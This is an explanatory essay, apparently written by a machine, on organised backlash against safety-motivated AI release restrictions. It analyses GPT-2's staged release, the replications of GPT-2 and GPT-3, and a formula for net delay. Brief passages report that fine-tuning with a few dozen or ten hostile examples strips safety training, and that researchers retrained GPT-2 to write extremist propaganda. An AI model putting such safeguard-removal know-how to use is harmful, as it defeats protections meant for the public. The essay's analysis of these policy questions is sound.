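# Backlash and Counter-Mobilization After Safety-Motivated AI Release Restrictions

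## What counts as a backlash, and how to measure it against the delay

An AI release restriction limits who may obtain or use an AI model, or what they may use it for. Either the company that built the model or a government may set it. Safety-motivated restrictions have often met organised opposition, beginning with the first well-known case, OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Opponents have rebuilt withheld models, campaigned for publication and retaliated politically, all of which are forms of counter-mobilization. Most restrictions aim to gain time, and a reaction can use up some of it, so judging a restriction fairly requires estimating both the time gained and the time lost.

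### Weights and the ways of limiting access

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Weights are open if anyone may download them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) identifies the regulatory problem as the holder's ability to run, retrain and deploy the model without going back to a central provider.

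*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable weights. The two most important to the safety argument are that the developer cannot withdraw access and cannot monitor use. The holder can also remove safeguards, and Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that this can be done in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Because a developer cannot take back published weights, withholding them keeps the decision open while people study the risks.

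In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and the strongest last, and can watch what people do with each version before deciding on the next. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) similarly argued for publishing AI research more slowly, to leave more time to digest each paper and weigh its risks.

Under served access, people use the model through the developer's website or programming interface, and the weights stay on the developer's computers. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises his case for it, which is that the developer can enforce rules, monitor what users do and cut them off. This protection can fail if the developer also lets customers retrain the model. Gomes describes an experiment in which ten hostile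 training examples, costing less than $0.20, broke the safety training of a model that OpenAI served through its own interface and allowed customers to retrain.

A developer may instead give the model only to vetted partners, usually people who defend computer systems or study risks. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) explains why a head start might help them. An attacker who finds a software flaw only has to turn it into a weapon, while a defender has to build and test a repair, so the same AI model speeds up the attacker's whole job more than the defender's. Early access for defenders offsets this. In the paper's game-theoretic model, early access is the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulated cases, though the inputs are estimates elicited with language models, not records of attacks. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets a stricter condition for success. Partners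 must turn their access into working protection before attackers find a substitute or the model is released publicly, whichever comes first.

Developers also have to decide how strictly to vet partners. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three options for early access to AI for cyber defence: open trials for every security developer, selection of those able to meet specific needs of defenders, and refusal by default with exceptions for the most critical sectors. Developers can also give partners the model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting credentialed researchers download them, an arrangement based on biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank. But a partner with a copy can leak it, so this loses the main advantage of giving access only through a server.

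A usage policy leaves access broad but limits what people may use the model for. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to enforce one: asking users to declare their purpose and revoking access if they stray from it, admitting only trusted institutions, capping the number of outputs, and screening requests for forbidden subjects. The safety case for such a policy is that it makes misuse harder while most customers notice little.

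All of these limits depend on what other developers do. Goldstein and colleagues point out that restricting served models denies propagandists anything only while the best public model is clearly worse than the best served one and enough other companies restrict theirs too. Commey makes the more general point that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a similar ability. Counter-mobilization is one way new routes appear.

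### Reactance and the Streisand effect

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of why people push back against restrictions, and named the phenomenon reactance. *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, a 2015 review by Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, defines it as the motivation to regain a freedom after losing it or seeing it threatened. It grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. People in this state tend to be angry, rate the forbidden option more highly, and disparage whoever imposed the limit. Sometimes they do the forbidden thing.

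Three findings in the review bear on AI. People can feel reactance on behalf of others, so a restriction on a few researchers can anger many bystanders. An explanation can delay the response. In one experiment, people who imagined that a landlord had barred them from viewing a flat showed a faster heartbeat at once if the refusal seemed arbitrary, but only after a delay if it came with an explanation. People also tend to talk themselves into accepting a restriction that is sure to take effect, but resist one that might still fall through. A staged release or a negotiable usage policy might therefore provoke more resistance than a flat refusal, because people may think they can change it through pressure. These are experiments on individuals, though, and anger alone does not give people the means to train a large model.

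The Streisand effect, which is often confused with reactance, occurs when an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. Unlike reactance, it doesn't require anyone to mind the restriction, only publicity. The name comes from a 2003 lawsuit in which Barbra Streisand tried to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website. About six people had downloaded the picture before she sued, and more than 420,000 visited the site in the following month. Most of those visitors had lost no freedom and had no grievance, but had simply heard about the photograph.

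Anecdotes like this one exaggerate how often suppression backfires, because people rarely retell the cases in which it worked. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) offers a better measurement, using the 25 titles that American schools and libraries banned most often. Because bans began at different times in different states, the paper uses a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in a title's library loans after a ban with the change over the same months for similar unbanned books, which removes any trend that affected both groups alike. Loans of the banned books rose by 12 percent relative to the others. The rise was 11.2 percent in states with no bans, which fits a response to news of the bans better than defiance by the people under them. Books by lesser-known authors accounted for the whole increase, and titles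 that drew more attention on Twitter gained more.

So the effect is real but modest, at least for these books, which were the most notorious ones. It also depended on the bans being local, which let curious readers borrow the books elsewhere. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to a national ban. Private weights are more like a book whose only copy is in a safe. Publicity can make many people want the model, but somebody still has to steal it or build another.

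People may also get around a restriction without being angry or curious. When China's government suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, the service lost users there, so the block produced no Streisand effect. Many of those who stayed installed software to get around the block, mostly to keep using Instagram, and the same software gave them access to Twitter and other sites that the government had blocked for years. Developers who have built a product on a served model and then lose access are in much the same position.

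In 2020, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute considered whether strict publication norms might create a "black market" for risky research, out of reach of ordinary criticism. It thought this unlikely because researchers at universities and companies need reputable publications for their careers and gain little from releasing work through other channels. The argument is sound for those researchers but much weaker for volunteers and new companies, because they can make a name for themselves by publishing what a famous laboratory would not.

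### The delay in three dates

Suppose a developer restricts a model, and at some later time anyone can download weights of equal ability, whether that developer published them or someone else did. Let r be the date on which such open access would have come without the restriction. Let n be the date on which it would have come with the restriction in place but no reaction to it, and let a be the date on which it actually came. Then:

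- gross delay = n − r
- reactance effect = n − a
- net delay = a − r

The net delay is the gross delay minus the reactance effect. Despite its name, the reactance effect covers delay lost through any reaction to the restriction, whether people reacted because they were angry, inconvenienced or hoping to make money.

In a hypothetical case, a developer withholds model weights that it would have published on 1 March 2030. If everyone else had carried on as planned, another company would have published an equally good open model on 1 March 2031. But volunteers who object to the decision start a replication (an independent attempt to build an equal model) and publish the result on 1 November 2030. The gross delay is twelve months, the reactance effect is four months, and the net delay is eight months. The reaction therefore removed a third of the delay that the restriction would have caused.

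Many companies would keep their weights private for commercial reasons anyway. In their case, a restriction announced in the name of safety delays nothing, so r and n are the same date, and any replication that the announcement provokes makes the net delay negative. Other developers can also follow the example and hold back their own models, in which case a falls later than n and the net delay exceeds the gross delay.

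Only a is on record. The date r depends on what the developer would have done, and past habits or published plans often give a fair idea of that. The date n is harder to estimate because once people have reacted, nobody can observe the same restriction without the reaction. The library study addressed this by using a large set of comparable books that nobody had banned, but no such set of comparable frontier models exists.

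One way to estimate n is from the usual lag of open models behind closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of six months to a year, and adds that the gap has narrowed considerably. The figure will soon be out of date, and it is also biased. People were already reacting to closed models when the lag was measured, so it is closer to a typical a − r than to n − r, and using it for the gross delay will tend to hide part of the reactance effect.

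Another way to think about n is to use Commey's model, which treats the wait for a substitute as random, with a constant rate λ and an expected length of 1/λ years. Independent development, theft, leaks and rival releases each have their own rate, the first to succeed ends the wait, and the rates add up. A protest replication, which Commey does not discuss, can be added as another route. If the ordinary routes have a combined rate of 1 per year, the expected wait is twelve months. Adding a replication effort with a rate of 0.5 per year shortens it to 1/1.5 years, or eight months, as in the invented case. But the rates add only if the routes are independent, and volunteers who would otherwise have worked on a different open model shorten the wait by less than this sum suggests.

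Net delay also measures only when everyone gets access, and some people find a substitute sooner. In Commey's baseline, whose numbers are assumptions, sophisticated attackers find one after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. A restriction could therefore achieve a long net delay and still leave defenders without a substitute after the attackers who worry them most have found one.

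### Whether the restriction caused the reaction

A replication that follows a restriction may not be a response to it. Three kinds of evidence help show whether it is, but each has a weakness.

Stated motives are the most direct evidence of backlash. For example, a project's founders may write that they began because a company refused to publish. Statements from the first days of the work are more reliable than interviews given years later, when founders may say they were defending open science even if their main motive was a gap in the market.

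Start dates are harder to embellish. If the work began before the restriction, the restriction did not prompt it, although the publicity may have sped it up by bringing in money and volunteers. A start within days or weeks after the announcement suggests that the restriction did prompt the work.

The size of the effect depends mostly on what rivals were already building. Suppose that in the invented case another company had already scheduled an equal open model for 15 November 2030. Then n is 15 November, and the reactance effect shrinks from four months to two weeks. The volunteers are just as angry and still replicate the model, but their work makes little difference to when the public gets one. Sincere motives and prompt start dates can establish that people reacted, but estimating how much the reaction shortened the delay also requires looking at the competition.

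The same caution applies to evidence of evasion. Gomes argues that restrictions push demand towards unsupervised channels, and cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is evidence that employees evade bans, but it does not show that anyone used the tools more because of a ban, which a reactance effect would require.

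### Political reactions

Much counter-mobilization does not change a, the date of open access. An open letter, a lawsuit or a cancelled government contract may leave the weights no more available than before, and government retaliation against a developer may even reduce access. Limits on use are also hard to measure this way, because a customer who loses permission for one purpose is not waiting for a download, and there may be no date of open access to measure.

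Reactions of this kind need three measures of their own. The first is whether a legislature, agency or court changed what developers may or must restrict. The second is whether the developer reversed its policy, how long that took, and how much of the restriction survived. The third is the financial cost, including lobbying, legal fees and lost contracts. The book-ban study shows how to collect such evidence and how far to trust it. It examined campaign emails from 245 political accounts and found a marked rise in mentions of book bans, mainly from Republicans. It also found that Republican candidates for the House of Representatives gained donations relative to Democrats, but only in conservative states, and it presents this link as a correlation.

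None of these quantities can be converted into months of delay. A campaign that does not change one model's release date can still make the next restriction harder to impose, or persuade a developer not to try, and a delay figure for the first model would not include either effect.

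## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 and declined to publish the strongest version. The people involved explained the decision in unusual detail, in blog posts and in interviews with Toby Shevlane, who studied the episode for his Oxford doctorate. Their accounts provide dates for r and a in the delay calculation and help narrow down n.

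### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) includes a fluent news story that the model wrote from a two-sentence prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI acknowledged that a good sample usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

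OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes and published them smallest first.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the model published | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A paper, and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models |
| 20 August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

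(It first counted the two smaller models as 117 and 345 million parameters.)

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only a further public discussion in six months, and it did not begin to speak of a staged release until May. Nobody outside OpenAI could know in February that the other models would follow, so the researchers who protested in the first weeks were objecting to what looked like an outright refusal to release them.

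From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models with selected partners, and by August it had four. Cornell University studied how readily people believed machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI said it worried that people would misuse the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or faked content on social media, and produce spam. It expected some researchers to be able to reproduce the model anyway, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first, so the field would have time to discuss the consequences.

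*The Artefacts of Intelligence* reports further reasons for the staged release, which employees gave to Shevlane. A senior employee he calls Cameron remembered sitting in an airport that winter, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop, and being startled at how good the output had become. But Cameron also described the decision as partly symbolic. OpenAI expected rapid progress, and thought that if researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered. Rivalry with Google also played some part. In January, Google researchers had written about a related design and mentioned generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application. OpenAI assumed that Google would release its work in the normal way, and wanted to set the terms of the discussion first.

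The restriction was partly practice for later releases, which could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

### What researchers objected to

Many researchers thought GPT-2 was too ordinary to justify special treatment. One joked on Twitter that the model had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points, adding, "So it's dangerous now." Others thought it was too easy to copy. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two.

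Access to the model also caused resentment. OpenAI had briefed a few journalists before the announcement, and The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* quotes the researcher Matt Gardner complaining that reporters had seen the large model when no researcher he knew of had. Shevlane has a good explanation for this resentment. A powerful new ability both earns scientific credit and creates risk, so a laboratory that warns about its own model is, in effect, claiming a breakthrough. University researchers already felt that companies took more than their share of the credit.

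Hugh Zhang, an editor at an online AI magazine, made the fullest argument for publication in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about fallout does not protect anyone from it, he argued, but people who know that photographs can be faked are much harder to fool. He concluded that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make it widely known, and that withholding GPT-2 would do the opposite while weakening the open culture that had helped AI research thrive. Jeremy Howard also made a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), though he would not say whether OpenAI had been wrong. Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, arguing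 that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people were relying on social media for the truth more than ever before.

Zhang's own example counts partly against him. Stalin could alter photographs because the public did not yet know this was possible, and a short delay in release is meant to cover that period. Zhang partly conceded this when he allowed that a small gap between paper and code might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology. He asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was one. From May onwards, OpenAI did something close to that, but without committing to a date.

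### Leahy's model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who later co-founded the open-source group EleutherAI, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had already released a model slightly larger than any OpenAI had released by then.

His motives come close to textbook reactance. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He said that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", and that restricting something makes it more enticing to someone with a hacker's temperament. He thought the same mystique would put off established academics. The timing also fits, because he worked from code that OpenAI had published in February. He estimated that this code was about 80 percent of what he needed, and the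 rest took him about 200 hours.

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted his plan, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its policy director, and two of GPT-2's creators. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. The call changed Leahy's view of the risks, but he still intended to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but argued that a laboratory would one day need time to check a truly dangerous system, and that researchers should get used to respecting such pauses now. Leahy changed his mind at once because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that norm. On 13 June, a week after making his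 case for release, Leahy (2019) announced that he would keep the model private.

Leahy's model turned out to be not nearly as good as OpenAI's. Zellers, a researcher who had built a similar system, thought Leahy had got almost everything right but had used too little data. In his *Addendum*, Leahy maintained that the weakness did not affect his argument, and that even a poor model might help somebody build a better one. Even if that is so, publishing it would hardly have changed when the public got a model as good as GPT-2.

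### OpenGPT-2

On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published one.

They had first wanted to study GPT-2 but had not got access. They also wanted an open version that researchers could compare later models against. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues justified releasing their copy by arguing that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that since two master's students with no experience in language modelling had just copied it, many other people could too. They also considered release a reasonable first step towards countering abuse, because large language models were the best tool for spotting machine-written text.

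The post put the cost of training at about $50,000, the price of renting the computers for one run. The whole project used about $500,000 of computing because the students trained ten models with slightly different methods and data, and the first turned out to be the best. They first quoted the larger figure but removed it after a reader asked who had a spare $500,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train the model for under $10,000.

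The students had asked GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no answer. They didn't consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing, so nobody had the chance to persuade them as Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy. It's hard to know if they would have been persuaded. Leahy was open to an argument about norms, whereas the students were partly trying to show that the restriction did not work.

### Google's free computing

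Google paid for both projects' main training runs through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lent researchers Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. Leahy had access to a few TPUs, but they lacked the memory for the full model, and he had "basically given up" when the programme's staff wrote to ask for feedback. He mentioned what he was trying to build, and they offered him a whole pod, a large cluster of linked chips. He estimated that he used about $43,000 worth of computing. Gokaslan and Cohen got access through someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme. Google's staff were glad to help but asked them to publish quietly, because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention.

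Gokaslan explained this generosity as marketing. Programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to a particular kind of chip, so those who start on TPUs tend to stay on them, and companies that later build on their work have to pay Google. GPT-2 was excellent marketing because for a while it was much easier to train on TPUs than on anything else. NVIDIA, the main rival, responded in August 2019 by releasing code for training such models on its own chips and announcing a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. It did not publish that model's weights, and Cameron told Shevlane that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity.

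This makes it harder to attribute the replications to backlash. The students objected to OpenAI withholding the model, but nearly all of the money came from a company that sold chips, and it would have wanted people to train large models on its hardware anyway. OpenAI's refusal probably made sponsoring a replication better advertising, because it made GPT-2 famous. Without the sponsorship, Leahy would have stopped, but Gokaslan believed that he and Cohen could have found the computing elsewhere, for instance from a friend at a start-up with unused credits.

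### Developers who followed OpenAI's example

Several organisations that could have undermined OpenAI's staged release chose not to. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own GPT-2 soon after the announcement and wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair, since the company had borrowed so much from OpenAI, and that they expected the full release soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. It thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but held back out of respect for colleagues who disagreed.

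Grover is a more ambiguous case. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it in April and May 2019 to write and detect fake news articles. Participants in their study found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team withheld the largest generator from the public. Zellers thought the detector was protection enough, but he told Shevlane that he had not wanted to "rub people the wrong way". He still sent the weights to researchers who emailed him, after little more than an internet search for their names, and the team published its training code. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted that code to build OpenGPT-2, so although Grover's team had followed OpenAI's example, its work made it much easier for others to defy OpenAI's restrictions. *Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019) suggests a more formal arrangement,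 in which reviewers would study a smaller model and vote on whether the larger one should be published.

In September, the software company Salesforce departed from OpenAI's approach by releasing CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the style of its output, including that of a conspiracy-theory forum. Its researchers argued that self-imposed moratoriums could not govern misuse. They consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, who gave them a list of questions to consider but made no recommendation. The Grover team released its largest model the same month, saying that similar models were now public.

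Shevlane thinks companies found it easier than universities to hold back their work, because managers can block a paper and press officers worry about headlines. The pattern is loose, since Salesforce, a company, published, while the partly academic Grover team waited for months. Still, it helps explain why the first open equivalent of GPT-2 came from two students.

### How long the delay lasted

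OpenAI had released GPT-2's predecessor, and researchers at the time normally published a model with its paper, so 14 February is a fair date for r. OpenGPT-2 appeared on 22 August. If it counts as equal to GPT-2, the net delay was 189 days. Assuming for now that without replications the public would have had to wait for OpenAI's final release on 5 November, the gross delay was 264 days. The reactance effect was then 75 days, or about 28 percent of the gross delay.

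Gokaslan and colleagues reported that OpenGPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Shevlane read the same numbers as showing that it was generally slightly worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and better than the 774-million one. Those two models differed little in practice. In a Cornell survey that OpenAI cited in November, people rated the credibility of text from the largest model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. If credibility is what matters for disinformation, OpenAI had already made most of that capability public when it released the 774-million model on 20 August, and OpenGPT-2 could add only a little two days later.

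Taken together, the replications probably changed the date of OpenAI's final release, though nobody has recorded by how much. If they brought it forward, n is later than 5 November and the reactance effect is larger than 75 days. In May OpenAI had said that the "evolving replication landscape" informed its decisions, and Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to its final decision. OpenAI's public statements suggest that OpenGPT-2 alone made no difference. The laboratory had already said on 20 August that it planned to release the full model "in a few months", and in November it wrote that it had kept to the original plan even though others had published larger models. But that plan took shape after Leahy's announcement and the talks with the five other groups.

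Another developer might have published an equal model first, which limits how much this matters. Salesforce was building CTRL for its own research. If it would have published in September regardless, OpenAI's schedule doesn't affect the estimate, and the reactance effect was less than six weeks. Including Hugging Face lowers the estimate further, because its restraint was also a reaction to OpenAI's decision. Had it followed its usual habits, an open equivalent might have appeared in May. The table shows how much the estimate depends on n. The 2020 date is invented for illustration, and the September date is approximate.

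| What would have happened without a reaction | n | Gross delay | Reactance effect | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases on the same date | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | 75 days | 189 days |
| OpenAI waits a full year | 14 February 2020 | 365 days | 176 days | 189 days |
| Salesforce publishes CTRL anyway | mid-September 2019 | about 213 days | about 24 days | 189 days |
| Hugging Face publishes its own model | 9 May 2019 | 84 days | −105 days | 189 days |

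The negative figure in the last row means that imitation would have added more delay than defiance removed. That row is speculative because Hugging Face never showed that its large model matched OpenAI's. The third row seems the most likely to be close, which would make 75 days an overestimate. The net delay is 189 days in every row. Shevlane's own estimate is that a malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months for a comparable download, and someone willing to deceive Zellers by email might have had a model good at writing fake news by the end of May.

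### What happened to the feared misuse

OpenAI watched for misuse between releases. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It attributed the early talk of misuse to media attention. If that is right, the talk was a small Streisand effect of the announcement.

OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of monitoring misses what people do in private. Its partners at Middlebury showed that the danger was at least possible by retraining GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Still, the full model's weights have been public since November 2019, and the fears look exaggerated for a model this weak. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark himself as saying that people in the field have "a poor record" of predicting when such risks will arrive and how severe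 they will be. By 2024, anyone could train a model comparable to GPT-2 for about $20.

If misuse was unlikely anyway, the six-month delay prevented little of it and was valuable mainly as a precedent. Some observers saw it that way at the time. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, said that the staged release had not been very useful because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might make people consider the option in future.

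### Did withholding slow work on detection?

Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Zellers told Shevlane that not releasing such models was the biggest danger, because attackers would eventually build their own and no defence would be ready.

OpenAI's results partly support them. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and detectors trained on that text were more accurate and robust, so researchers did need text from the largest model. But in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling method, including the largest model, which is enough to train a detector without the weights.

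The samples could not show how attackers would adapt, such as by retraining the model on their own material or changing how it picks each word. OpenAI's usual method chose only from the most likely words, which makes the text unnaturally predictable and easier to detect. Zellers's group wanted to test a less predictable method. OpenAI offered them a demonstration version of a smaller model, but they could not change its method, so they built Grover instead. This took only about two months, but other groups may have lacked the skill or computing power to do the same and gone without a model.

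Withholding the full model may have hindered detection research, but it did not deprive the public of a working detector, because access to the model did not produce one. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, while existing methods reached the low to middle nineties. The detector it released in November caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text. A detector that wrongly flagged even 1 percent of human writing would flag 10,000 of every million genuine posts. Shevlane adds that websites would also have to be willing to pay for detectors, and users to put up with them.

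The lack of access did more to undermine the restriction itself. Zellers's group and the Brown students both set out to study GPT-2, and both built their own version when OpenAI would not give them what they needed. A larger partner programme might have removed their reason for doing so, but it would also have increased the risk of leaks.

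## OpenAI's closed GPT-3 and the projects to rebuild it, 2020 to 2022

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. It did not publish the weights, even of the smaller versions. Two weeks later it began giving approved users access to the model through a programming interface, or API. Three groups then built open models of the same kind, and all three gave closed access as a reason. The first open copy of GPT-2 had taken about six months, but nearly thirty months after the GPT-3 paper there was still no model of clearly equal ability that anyone could download.

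### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the weights. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large that hardly anyone except big companies could afford to run them, and an API would make them available to smaller firms. Third, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. Because OpenAI could not predict what people would do with GPT-3, it thought that starting with a few users and adding more over time was "inherently safer" than publishing a model it could never recall.

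OpenAI had worried about disinformation with GPT-2, and the API gave it some ways to address it. Its staff reviewed each product built on GPT-3 before launch, asking how risky it was, who would use it and how freely they could steer the model. OpenAI was most wary of products that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and considered a product safer if it had human checks, content filters or limits on length. It promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

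The commercial reason alone may have been enough for OpenAI to keep GPT-3 closed. In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products, and that licence would have been hard to sell if anyone could download the model. OpenAI (2024) repeated both motives in a comment to the US government. As an example of the safety benefit, it said that it had worked with Microsoft to catch state-backed hackers using its later models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had cut off their access. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies.

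Because OpenAI had both commercial and safety motives, it is very uncertain when it would have released the weights without the safety restriction, a date called r here. If OpenAI would have kept GPT-3 private for commercial reasons anyway, its safety policy did not delay the release. If it would otherwise have published the weights with the paper, r is 28 May 2020. This is plausible because OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 less than seven months earlier, although it had never tried to sell GPT-2. The estimates below use the May date, which assumes that the restriction caused the longest delay it could have.

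### The waiting list

The API began as a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Applicants filled in a form about their background and why they wanted access, and Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API* describes how OpenAI admitted developers in batches. Academics had a separate programme, which had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020. OpenAI had admitted only a very small number of them and was giving priority to research on fairness and representation.

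OpenAI then widened access. By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. On 18 November 2021, seventeen months after the API opened, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list. It said better safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free filter for harmful text. It still reviewed products, accepted developers only from certain countries and banned political and adult content.

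The list caused some of the same frustration as OpenAI's small partner programme for GPT-2. In EleutherAI (2021), a light-hearted history of the first group to attempt a copy, the engineer Shivanshu Purohit describes himself as "one of the salty people" who had not yet got access. In August 2020 he heard that people on the internet were rebuilding GPT-3, and went to see how they could possibly do it.

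### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for anyone who wanted to copy GPT-3 in the open. Leahy was the student who had decided not to publish his own version of GPT-2 the year before, and he still had access to the Google chips he had used for it. *EleutherAI* (2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted a comparable model to be available for public study, so that its dangers would not stay "hidden behind closed doors".

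OpenAI had not released its training data, so the volunteers assembled their own, an 800-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile, and published it on 1 January 2021. The next day they announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, for enough graphics chips to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave asked for no money, but EleutherAI would thank it publicly, try to make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

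In March 2021 the group released GPT-Neo, two small models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters that had been on its hard drives for months. It was surprised by how many people wanted them. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. By then the code for a full-sized copy was nearly ready, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's new cluster. The group eventually trained a 20-billion-parameter model there, GPT-NeoX-20B. When the group released the weights on 9 February 2022, the model was the largest language model that anyone could freely download, though it was clearly weaker than GPT-3.

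EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* makes the group's case for publishing. It argues that OpenAI did more than 99 percent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which revealed that a known design would improve greatly if someone simply made it bigger. Any well-funded organisation could now build such a model. The group expected the most dangerous 1 percent of bad actors to cause more than 99 percent of the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. Publishing the weights would let safety researchers with little money study how such models worked inside. The group compared paid APIs to security theatre. But it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it somehow had one, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

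Leahy also said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* that the cost of convincing digital content would inevitably fall, whatever his group released. He was right about large companies, several of which built models comparable to GPT-3 within two years. EleutherAI had also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build a GPT-3, just about anyone could. But the volunteers did not manage it, so that part of the argument for inevitability failed.

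### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta and a French-backed collaboration called BigScience both reached GPT-3's size, and both published in the middle of 2022.

| | EleutherAI | Meta | BigScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | July 2020 | about October 2021 | May 2021 |
| Largest model | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | BLOOM, July 2022 |
| Parameters | 20 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
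| Who provided the computing | Google, then CoreWeave | Meta | French research agencies |
| Who could download the weights | Anyone | Approved researchers | Anyone |

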